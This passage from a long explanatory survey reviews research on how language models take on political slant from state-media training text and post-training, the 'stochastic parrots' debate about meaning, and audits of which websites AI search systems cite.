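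In study 4, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was originally Chinese, chose the one more favourable to its subject. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For a control set of questions about other countries and leaders, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

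Results on the control questions varied more than their average suggests. Most of the assistants preferred the Chinese-prompted answer on some questions and the English-prompted answer on others, and these preferences partly cancel out in the average. In a larger version of the study, with 828 questions and language models as judges, Chinese prompts also tended to produce more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for the United Kingdom and the United States. Chinese state media might explain the results for Russia and North Korea too, but the study did not test what those media say about either country.

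For China itself, the judges preferred the Chinese-prompted answer 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Within each company, the larger model had the larger gap.

Because researchers' questions can be artificial, Study 5 used 822 real Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users had agreed to share, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers sent each one to the same four models in Chinese and in English, and all four again answered more favourably in Chinese.

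In a sample of WildChat prompts about Chinese politics, nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and about 30% asked for information or an opinion. Someone who wants an essay for a Chinese school may well want the official view, and a model that supplies it arguably does what the user asked. Study 5 shows that the language gap appears with realistic wording, but not how often the gap misleads anyone. Political prompts made up only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in the collection.

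### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, the same gap should appear in other countries with controlled media. Study 6 covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. This rule excluded languages such as Spanish and Arabic, because many governments influence what people publish in them. The study put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

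The less free a country's press was, the more prompts in its own language tended to produce answers that favoured its government, leaders and institutions, compared with prompts in English. In countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similar or the national language was slightly more critical. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the index with other measures of media freedom, and largely held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison.

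This is a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many ways. Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, for instance, have much less text online than Sweden or Italy, and a model that is weak in a language might give blander answers in it. To test for this, the researchers asked about the United States in each language. If blandness explained the correlation, those answers should also have been more favourable in the languages of less free countries, but they showed no similar relationship with press freedom. Answers about China were somewhat more favourable in those languages, which the model's general weakness in them would not easily explain either.

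Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a lot on a subject, repeat the same wording, and use a language that is scarce in the training data and belongs mainly to one country. Institutions other than governments also fit this description. In a smaller study of official vaccine schedules, the researchers found signs that public health bodies influence models in the same way. They found no evidence that any government had set out to influence models.

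### Other explanations for the language gap

General sentiment may well explain some of the gap between Chinese and English answers, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, and their posts would then make a model more favourable in Chinese even if the government had never scripted an article. Random Chinese pages did make the small model more favourable. But in study 3 by Waight and colleagues, scripted news had a larger effect than those pages, and in their study 6, answers in the languages of countries with a free press were not more favourable to those countries' governments.

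In Chinese text, the state's influence seems hard to separate completely from citizens' own opinions. Citizens write much of the text that the state doesn't script, but they read state-scripted news and write under censorship. A cheerful post about the Communist Party might reflect a sincere opinion, years of official news or a wish to stay out of trouble.

Language also changes political answers in ways not obviously connected to state media. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that English prompts produced the most libertarian-left answers, while prompts in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian often produced more centrist or right-leaning ones. Suggested causes include translation, cultural assumptions in the training corpora and the models' uneven skill across languages. Slovenia's press is far freer than China's, so a difference between English and another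 language does not by itself show government influence.

Translation could create a false gap if it made Chinese answers sound warmer. The researchers therefore had models judge each pair twice, once with both answers in English and once with both in Chinese, and averaged the results. If translation made answers warmer in general, the effect should also have appeared on questions about the United States, but those showed no clear preference. An error that affected only Chinese political terms could still bias the result, but only if it favoured the government in both directions of translation.

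Biased judging is a more serious worry, because language models rated the answers in most of the studies and may share the slant being studied. The best evidence against this is the human audit in study 4, in which people found much the same gap. The researchers also used human ratings of a sample to correct the models' scores statistically, which barely changed the results. In study 6, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude answers similarly. Study 3 is less protected against this bias, because its main results depend on GPT-4o as the only judge.

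Post-training is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A company might train its model to be cautious about Chinese politics in Chinese, or work mainly on making its English answers balanced and leave the Chinese answers closer to the raw corpus. Study 3 avoids this problem by giving every version the same post-training, but outsiders cannot do that with ChatGPT. In the same experiment, the added news had a smaller effect when the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese. Those instructions were general, so post-training may weaken a political slant even when nobody designs it to do so.

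### Do newer models show the same pattern?

By the time *Nature* published the paper, the companies had largely retired the models it tested, so the researchers repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 with models from late 2025 and 2026 and published the results on the project's website. According to *Model Audit*, the website's report on study 4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and four slightly older models all still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six language models judged the answers, so the result depends less on any one model's bias.

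Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss slant, because a small gap can mean either that the model has little slant or that it has the same slant in every language. The judges preferred DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese-prompted answers about China only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already strongly favourable to China and described the Chinese legal system as fundamentally fair and just. In a separate comparison between models, it was the most pro-China in both languages.

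Refusals make the new results harder to compare with the older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in at least one language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. The original study sent refusals to the judge, where they usually lost, but the new one leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. The remaining answers might not represent what the model would say about the most sensitive subjects.

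*Cross-National Audit* reports that the press-freedom pattern also holds for the newer models. Refusal rates again ranged widely, from 2.5% of prompts for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state-coordinated phrases. Some of that rise may come from a change in the test, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment. They also began to accept the right ending anywhere in the answer, but did so for both old and new models.

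Nobody has repeated the training experiment on a model of this size, so the causal evidence still comes from two small Llama models. None of the six studies tested an agent that searches the web. An agent that receives a question in Chinese may also search in Chinese, and the pages it finds could widen or narrow the gap.

### Does the slant come from pretraining or post-training?

For several years, researchers mostly assumed that a model's political slant came from its training text. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, reported that pretrained models had political leanings that reinforced the polarisation in that text, and that these leanings carried over into hate speech and misinformation detectors. Language models were then much weaker than today's, and few had the extensive post-training of a modern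 chatbot.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of English documents from open training corpora as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral, usually because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

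| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Post-training of Olmo 3 on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
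| DPO mix | Post-training of Olmo 3 on pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contains less political content but leans further left. The true imbalance may be larger in all six datasets, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the data with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, and put each one to each model in 72 wordings, 30 times per wording, to get reliable answers. The positions in the data and in the answers correlated at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already about 0.92 before any post-training and rose only to between 0.93 and 0.96 afterwards. These results suggest that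 pretraining sets the direction of the slant and post-training mostly strengthens it.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96. A model's answers would therefore match almost any of them, including ones it was not trained on. Each model's correlation also uses only eight data points, and Pythia's was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show that changing the data would change the model.

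In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about attitudes to countries. They used invented disputes to test seven small open models before and after post-training. In one dispute, a country shoots down another's military aircraft, and the two disagree about whether it crossed the border by accident. The model had to say which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' roles, and kept only the scenarios where the two answers were generally consistent.

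Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral on China. Afterwards, all three Western models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from −0.15 to +2.91 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model sides with China. Zero is neutral, and +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1. Qwen's developers had trained it mostly on Chinese text, according to Bladon and Bent, yet its strong preference for China appeared only after post-training.

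Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly in favour of China, and with only seven developers, the link between a model's country of origin and the direction of its shift could be chance. Bladon and Bent also accept that their test may miss preferences that a model has before post-training but does not express in a choice between A and B.

Bladon and Bent found a smaller language effect than Waight and colleagues did. Five of the seven post-trained models became more favourable to China in Chinese, while Qwen and Baichuan became less so. Post-training did not increase the average shift by a statistically significant amount. The results may differ because Bladon and Bent asked about invented disputes, which no newspaper has covered, whereas Chinese state media has written extensively about Xi Jinping and the National People's Congress, and a model can repeat what it learned from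 that coverage.

The two sets of results are compatible if a slant can enter during either pretraining or post-training. In study 3, a slant from the added pretraining text survived post-training, while Qwen's preference for China appeared only after post-training. Nobody outside the companies knows how much each stage contributes to any slant in ChatGPT or Claude, because finding out would require access to the training data and the model before post-training. DeepSeek-R1 gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99% of Waight and colleagues' prompts. This suggests that the difference comes from the developers' choices, though these could involve the training text as well as post-training.

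A model may also look neutral before post-training because it has no single viewpoint. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model tended to take on whichever voice the sentence suggested. It continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster for the American people, and "Donald Trump's presidency was" with a complaint about the environment. The average over many such prompts could be near the political middle even if hardly any single answer was. After post-training, the model described the policy or listed arguments on both sides.

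Tam's results also suggest caution about tests that force a model to choose. The post-trained model was balanced when it could write freely, but a model can't give a balanced answer to a question that allows only "agree" or "disagree". Much of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from such questions, including the voting-advice statements used by Ceron and colleagues. Those answers may still matter when an agent has to pick one option, but they are a poor guide to what it would write in a report.

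Tam found that the post-trained model still had an internal pattern that separates Republican from Democratic language, although it no longer affected ordinary answers much. Researchers could still use the pattern to push the output towards either party. Tam warns that a system that guesses users' politics and tailors its answers to them might do the same without anyone intending it. Someone who mentions voting Republican and someone who mentions voting Democrat could then ask the model the same question and get different slants, both learned from the same corpus.

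## Are language models stochastic parrots?

If models take on the gaps and slant of their training text, the simplest explanation is that they only repeat it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this idea its best-known name, "stochastic parrot". A parrot can repeat words without knowing what they mean, and "stochastic" means that chance plays a part. People now use the phrase for several different claims, some of which have held up much better than others.

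### What the 2021 paper argued

Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who worked on language technology at the University of Washington, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led a team on AI ethics at Google. Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" because Google had told its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. They wrote it when GPT-3 was new and ChatGPT did not exist. Part of the paper is about energy use and cost, but three of its claims concern how models depend on their sources.

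One claim is that language models have no access to meaning because their training data consists only of form, the written symbols themselves. People use language to convey intentions to someone whose beliefs they keep track of, but a model in training does not communicate with anyone. Bender and colleagues therefore describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities about how they combine. Readers then supply the meaning, because they are used to finding an intention behind any text.

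"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also claims that large web corpora over-represent dominant views and entrench them. People with less power are left out at every step, starting with access to the internet. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit. In surveys the paper cites, 67% of US Reddit users were men, and at most 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. Some older people blog against ageism, but few sites link to their blogs, so a crawler is less likely to find them.

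A language model also keeps reflecting the views that were current when its training data was collected, which the paper calls "value-lock". As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote and revised articles about earlier police shootings and connected those shootings with newer ones. A model trained before those edits would keep describing the earlier shootings in the old way.

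The remaining claim is that fluent text hides the fact that no person meant what it says. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Nobody had written "attack them", but readers of a fluent translation tend to take it for what the author meant, especially if they cannot read the original.

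### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, had already made the case about meaning in detail. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) The dispute goes back to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and M is the set of pairs that match an expression with the intent behind it. Understanding an expression means working out that intent, which concerns something outside language, such as getting a listener to open a window. A model trained on text alone is given expressions without the intents paired with them, so it has nothing from which to learn M.

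Their thought experiment has two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and in time learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can get by with praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

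The story predicts that the octopus will fail when past messages do not cover the situation, while the definition sets out what counts as understanding, however well the octopus behaves. Much of the later argument comes from confusing the prediction with the definition.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question and got useless answers. A current model answers it sensibly, but that proves little because the web is full of advice about bears. A fair test needs a task that no web page covers.

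They also limited their argument to training on form alone, and allowed that a model might learn some meaning from data that adds something to the text, such as pictures or labels for whether one sentence implies another. Developers now train many models on images, and post-training often rewards a model for solving a problem or writing code that passes its tests. The original argument therefore doesn't straightforwardly cover most models people use today.

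### A description or a hypothesis?

Bender still uses the phrase. In May 2026 she said that it is a description, not a hypothesis, and that "stochastic" allows for new combinations of words. A model that writes a sentence nobody has written before is therefore not a counterexample.

In a lecture that February, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), she also argued that the meaning of a conversation is not in its text. In one of her examples, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella asks a friend if it is raining, and the friend says yes. "So you do think I should take it," says the first person, and the friend replies, "I didn't say that." The friend had committed only to a claim about the weather, and the first person inferred the advice. Following the exchange requires working out what each person has committed to.

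If "stochastic parrot" only describes how developers build models, no behaviour can refute it, but we also can't infer from it what models are unable to do. Someone who says that an agent can't compare two studies of the minimum wage because it is a stochastic parrot is using the phrase as a hypothesis about the agent's abilities, which its behaviour could refute.

The 2021 paper similarly said that models succeed only at tasks they can approach by manipulating linguistic form. Even this claim is hard to test, since any task with written questions and answers might qualify. To test it, researchers need to specify which manipulations are too shallow to count as understanding.

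### Rules for languages that nobody speaks

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested the "strong stochastic parrot" hypothesis, which holds that surface patterns can explain everything a model writes: which symbols follow which, which words occur together, and simple regularities of syntax. The researchers described invented languages to models in plain English and gave no examples of correct output. They designed the languages' rules so that familiar word patterns would lead to the wrong answer.

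The researchers tested GPT-4o (listed as GPT-4 in an appendix), OLMo 2, Llama 3 and two modes of Qwen3, one that writes out intermediate reasoning before answering and one that answers directly. They count the two modes as separate models, for a total of five, although both use the same weights. Each model produced 50 outputs for each of seven rules. All but one of the rules came in three wordings, in case the phrasing affected the results.

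Three of the seven rules involved stories of about 20 sentences. For the baseline, the models wrote an ordinary English story. In another version, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw" and "jx", but still asked for an ordinary story. In the last version, the models had to write in a new language built from those pairs. If models merely echoed their prompts, the rare pairs should have appeared about equally often in both versions that included the list.

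Two more rules required the models to pair every verb with an irrelevant one, marked with the ending "-qw". The stricter rule also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning and feel random. One of the researchers' sample answers begins, "The sun rose studyqw over the horizon." The researchers scored each pair's similarity, with 1 for the closest match and values near 0 for unrelated words.

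The last two rules were translations with an answer key. One used letters and combined about 15 instructions. Some of these swapped the endings for past, present and future, so a model that copied an ending without translating it would get the tense wrong. The other used digits and punctuation and combined about 17 instructions. The models had to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The correct answer is:

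354075608095!-3408607095#-

In this system, 35 is a female pronoun and 4 makes it possessive, so 354 is "her". Zero is a space, 75 is "mother", 6 makes a noun possessive, and 8 is "cat". The verb "to be" is 9, a 5 after it marks the past tense, and the exclamation mark shows that the cat is happy. The hyphen ends the sentence. The answer looks almost nothing like the English original, so a model has to keep track of who owns what while replacing every symbol.

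The table gives median results. The translation scores measure how many short runs of characters an output shares with the key. Random strings had a median of zero on both.

| Model | Rare pairs when only shown | Rare pairs when told to use them | Verb similarity, "irrelevant" | Verb similarity, "unrelated" | Letter translation | Digit translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 56.6% | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
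| Qwen3, with reasoning | 2.1% | 62.9% | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3, direct | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.6% | 70.7% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 | 0.0% | 0.04% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The letter-pair figures for Llama 3 and Qwen3's direct mode come from raw outputs. For the other figures, the researchers first removed any commentary around the story.

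The digit translation is the most convincing test, because a model is very unlikely to produce the answer by chance. In the published list of outputs, four of the 50 from Qwen3 with reasoning match the key exactly, and several others differ only in leaving out the 4 that makes "her" possessive. The story test is much weaker because it counts letter pairs, so a page of meaningless pairs would pass. But it does show that most of the models responded differently to text they were supposed to use than to text that merely appeared in the prompt.

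The verb test gives evidence both for and against the view that language models are stochastic parrots. When told only to add an "irrelevant" verb, the models mostly added one very close in meaning, as patterns in ordinary English would lead them to do. They followed the instruction only when the prompt explained it in more detail. But surface patterns cannot easily explain that improvement, because the detailed prompt described a relation between meanings without naming any verbs to use.

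The researchers also checked whether the models might have seen the answers in training. They searched eight public corpora for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only a handful of matches to one phrase, all in unrelated contexts. They then tested infini-gram, a program that is about as close as software comes to a literal stochastic parrot. It finds the longest matching run of text in a corpus and predicts whatever followed it most often. Given a double-verb sentence that stopped at "flip a", it suggested "coin", and it predicted part of a correct translation for only one of 12 versions of the prompts.

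Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some outputs need a deeper explanation than surface patterns, not that models reason or understand as people do. Their results are the first from a larger project and come from models that are now old. Llama 3, the only model without post-training, did worst. It used the rare letter pairs no more reliably when told to than when it had only seen them, and its digit translations were no better than random strings. The evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of model the 2021 paper described, one trained only to predict text.

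Qwen3 scored 0.65 on the digits with written reasoning and 0.05 without it. The ability evidently depends on how people run a model as well as on its weights, so a shallow answer produced with little or no written reasoning is poor evidence of what the model can do.

### Internal maps and new proofs

Researchers have also looked inside models for something that text prediction alone might not seem to require. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or any indication that there was a board, but it learned to choose legal moves almost every time.

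The researchers then trained separate classifiers to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and these were wrong less than 2% of the time. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the model chose moves that were legal in the new position, so it was evidently using an internal board to pick its moves. An octopus that had heard only moves over the cable could have worked out the board in the same way.

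Such internal maps can be faulty even when a model answers the usual questions well. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a model on taxi routes through New York. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and its performance fell when the researchers forced it to take detours.

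Mathematics provides the clearest cases of models going beyond their sources. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two similar-looking quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. There is an efficient way to calculate the determinant using additions and multiplications, and the models proved that there is none for the permanent.

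No source contained the proof, because nobody had found one. Both companies also released versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so the proofs cannot just be fluent nonsense. Bender's description still fits in the sense that the proofs are new combinations of familiar symbols. But such combinations can include the solution to a problem that experts had failed to solve for more than 40 years, so we can infer very little from the description about what models can't do.

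### Does meaning need a link to the world?

Several philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the premise that text alone contains no meaning. Some hold that a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words and ideas. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that models may capture much of this meaning. Students learn what a monopsony is from its connections with employers, wages and competition, because they cannot see one as they can see a coconut. Text describes those connections at length.

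Another reply is that words must refer to things, but not every speaker needs direct contact with those things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell the two apart. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to models. The words in a training corpus come from people who used them to talk about real things, so a model's words may refer to those things too.

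A language model could be something like a library, whose books mean what their authors meant. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) identifies a difficulty with this view. A model can invent a name for something new, and no earlier author has settled what that name refers to. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own, at least in a limited sense.

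Bender could accept that a model's word "elm" refers to elms and still deny that the model means anything by its sentences. In the umbrella example, it is clear what "raining" refers to, but the friends disagree about what the speaker committed to. Whether a model can have a communicative intent depends partly on what an intent is, which experiments are unlikely to settle.

For someone using a web-grounded agent, it matters more whether the model preserves the relations between claims when it rewrites them. It must not confuse "the study found no effect" with "the study did not look for an effect", or one economist's view with another's. Researchers can test this without agreeing on a theory of meaning. The translation results suggest that models can preserve these relations, sometimes even when every symbol changes, but that they also make mistakes.

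### Is an answer from good sources still papier-mâché?

A natural objection to the parrot description is that agents now fetch reliable pages before they answer. Bender replies that papier-mâché made of good data is still papier-mâché. Even when the sources are excellent, an answer pieced together from them can't be read as if it were one of them.

Retrieval changes which facts appear in the answer. Lewis and colleagues tested their 2020 system on 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from each year and without retraining the model between tests. The system named the office-holder correctly about 70% of the time with the copy from the year in question, and at most 12% of the time with the other copy.

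Retrieval weakens the worry about value-lock, because a page written today can affect an answer today. But it cannot help with events that hardly anyone wrote about, and Bender and colleagues pointed out that poorly documented social movements would be missing from training data altogether.

Even with retrieval, the model writes the final sentences, and these can go beyond every page it read. Suppose one page reports that a small minimum-wage rise in one state caused no job losses, and another reports that a large rise in one city cut working hours. An agent might conclude that small rises are safe and large ones harmful, and cite both pages. Each page would give some support to its part of the conclusion, but neither study compared small rises with large ones, and neither author drew that conclusion. Amani and colleagues found that agents also add claims that no retrieved page supports.

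A careless student could make the same mistake in an essay, and a good teacher would check the reasoning against the sources. Checking an agent's sentence this way makes sense only if the sentence means something that the sources can support or contradict. The papier-mâché image is therefore too strong as an account of what agents write. It works better as a warning that an agent can combine reliable sources into an unreliable synthesis.

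Bender also objects that chatbots used for search detach knowledge from the people and places it came from, so users lose the chance to explore the sources for themselves. An ordinary results page lets a reader notice that one article comes from a trade union and the next from a restaurant lobby. Citations can restore some of this context if they are accurate and people open them.

### Understanding does not remove slant

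The claim about dominant views would hold even if models understood every word, because slant depends on which texts go in and how much the reader corrects for their bias. A student who has read only state newspapers may understand every article and still come away with the government's view of events. A photocopier understands nothing, yet its copies of a balanced set of articles are just as balanced as the originals.

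Understanding might even help a slant spread. A system that had learned the argument behind an official phrase could apply that argument to questions no article had raised, while a system that only copied could just repeat the phrase where it fitted. Greater ability did not seem to protect the models that Waight and colleagues tested, since each company's larger model had the bigger language gap.

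The 2021 paper was less accurate about which views would dominate. It predicted that English corpora would over-represent white supremacist and misogynistic views, but Ceron and colleagues later found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they examined. Both can be true, because a corpus can lean left overall and still contain far more racist text than a fair sample of people would write. But "dominant" is too vague to predict the slant of a particular corpus. The findings on state media are a closer match for the paper's warning that training data may favor "existing regimes of power".

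Accountability does not depend on understanding. An anonymous blogger understands the false story they publish, but nobody can hold them accountable for it. A company, however, can be accountable for a system that understands nothing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable without having to decide what the chatbot understood.

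Bender and colleagues suggested asking whether a system, "or the organization deploying the system", has accountability for the truth of its output. Law and company policy can therefore address their concern about text that nobody answers for, without waiting for better models. The concern is stronger for web-grounded agents than for the models of 2021, because an agent that misreads an article can produce a false sentence that the journalist never wrote and the developer never saw, and the user may pass it on as the journalist's.

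### Where parroting predicts the wrong answer

If web-grounded agents are stochastic parrots, their answers should reflect their sources roughly in proportion, and an agent should usually repeat the claims found on most of the pages. This is sometimes right. Models complete memorised lines of state propaganda, and the large models that Wright and colleagues tested repeated the same familiar claims more than the small ones did.

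In other cases the prediction fails. The system of Lewis and colleagues could answer correctly without help from its documents, and some documents in Zhao and colleagues' tests pushed answers the opposite way. Qwen 2.5's preference for China appeared only after post-training. In the invented-language experiment, GPT-4o mostly ignored the rare letter pairs unless the instructions called for them. An agent needs the same ability to ignore irrelevant text on a web page, but irrelevant content has swayed other models' decisions.

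An invented case shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose an agent finds ten pages about a minimum-wage rise. Nine of them copy one press release, which says that no jobs were lost, and the tenth is an independent study that found losses. An agent that repeated its sources in proportion would answer "no jobs lost" 90% of the time. One that weighed the evidence could start with even odds and multiply them by the strength of each independent source:

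odds after reading = odds before reading × r₁ × r₂ × …

Each r is the probability that the source would report what it did if no jobs had been lost, divided by the probability that it would if some had. Suppose r is 2 for the press release and 1/5 for the study. If the agent recognises the nine pages as copies, it counts the release once and gets odds of 2 to 5 that no jobs were lost, or a 29% chance. If it mistakes the copies for nine independent reports, it gets odds of 2⁹ to 5, or 512 to 5, which is a 99% chance.

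An agent that weighs its sources can therefore do much better than a parrot, or somewhat worse. Someone would have to outnumber the honest pages to mislead the parrot, but could mislead the weighing agent with just a few copies that looked independent. With these values, three copies would outweigh the study.

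## Which websites do agents rely on, and do their citations show it?

An agent can use only the web pages it finds, and users mostly learn which pages those were from its citations. Researchers have therefore audited citations from outside the system, by asking it a fixed set of questions and counting the websites its answers cite. Showing that a cited page affected the answer is much harder.

### AI search compared with Google and Bing

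*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, December 2025) compared six AI search systems with ordinary Google and Bing search on 55,936 queries. The AI systems were ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search. Nearly a quarter of the queries were keywords trending in the United States in July and August 2025. Most of the rest were questions that Google suggested for those keywords, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora.

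The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the search engines listed an average of 10.3 on their first page of results. Of all the websites that appeared, 37% appeared only in AI answers, 38% appeared in both AI answers and search results, and the remaining quarter appeared only in search results.

Ordinary search might still find the sites in the 37%, because Zhang and colleagues recorded only the first page of results. A site at the top of Google's second page counts as missing from Google. They also compared six AI systems with two search engines, and any six systems will return some sites that two do not. Still, the choice of system clearly matters. Even Google's search engine, AI Mode and Gemini, all run by the same company, differed by at least 30% in the sites they returned.

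When an AI system cited a site that a search engine also returned, the site's most common position in the search results was first, which accounted for 23% of the overlaps with Bing and 15% of those with Google. We would expect this if agents inherit the rankings of the search engines they use.

The sites in AI answers were no more credible or politically neutral than those in ordinary search results, according to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The sources of all eight systems leaned left on average for these queries. The credibility scores are hard to interpret because Wikipedia, which scores −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10, made up nearly a third of the rated citations. Gemini had the lowest credibility score, but Wikipedia supplied 41% of its rated citations, so a reader who trusts Wikipedia more than the raters do would rank the systems differently.

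ChatGPT cited the news agencies Reuters and AP more often than the search engines returned them. It is impossible to tell from the counts whether the model is more likely to cite a page because it carries one of those names, or whether its own search returned more of their pages.

### Political mentions before two elections

An audit can also count what the results mention. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, March 2026) did this for the weeks before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. The study used bots that imitated users in five European countries and 15 US counties and asked neutral questions such as "who should I vote for". They collected 4,358 pages of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, but only 205 answers from ChatGPT and Copilot.

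Before the European election, the radical right's share of political mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of news coverage. Its share on ChatGPT was also above its share in the polls, but not above its share of news coverage. The researchers counted names in headlines and web addresses, regardless of whether the article praised a party or warned about it.

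In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results were ones that mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% excluding the economy. Copilot's mix of issues resembled Bing's, with a slight tilt towards Democratic concerns that could be chance. Microsoft runs both, and Copilot had live web access, so it may have got its mix from Bing. This is weak evidence, because there were only 77 US answers, split between two models. ChatGPT had no web access in the study, so its answers reflect its weights and don't show what a search would have added.

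### Which sites does ChatGPT cite?

An audit in June and July 2026 provides much better evidence about current products. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview 20 mental health questions in English, and three of them in six other languages. They asked each question more than once and recorded 15,942 citations from 1,140 answers.

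Ten websites received 43.6% of the English citations. The most prominent included the Mayo Clinic and the US government's biomedical library, which runs the PubMed index of research papers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that any error or gap on so few sites would reach many people. The risk is smaller for a site like PubMed, which leads to papers by thousands of independent researchers, than for a site where one editorial team writes everything, so the percentage overstates the risk from sites like PubMed.

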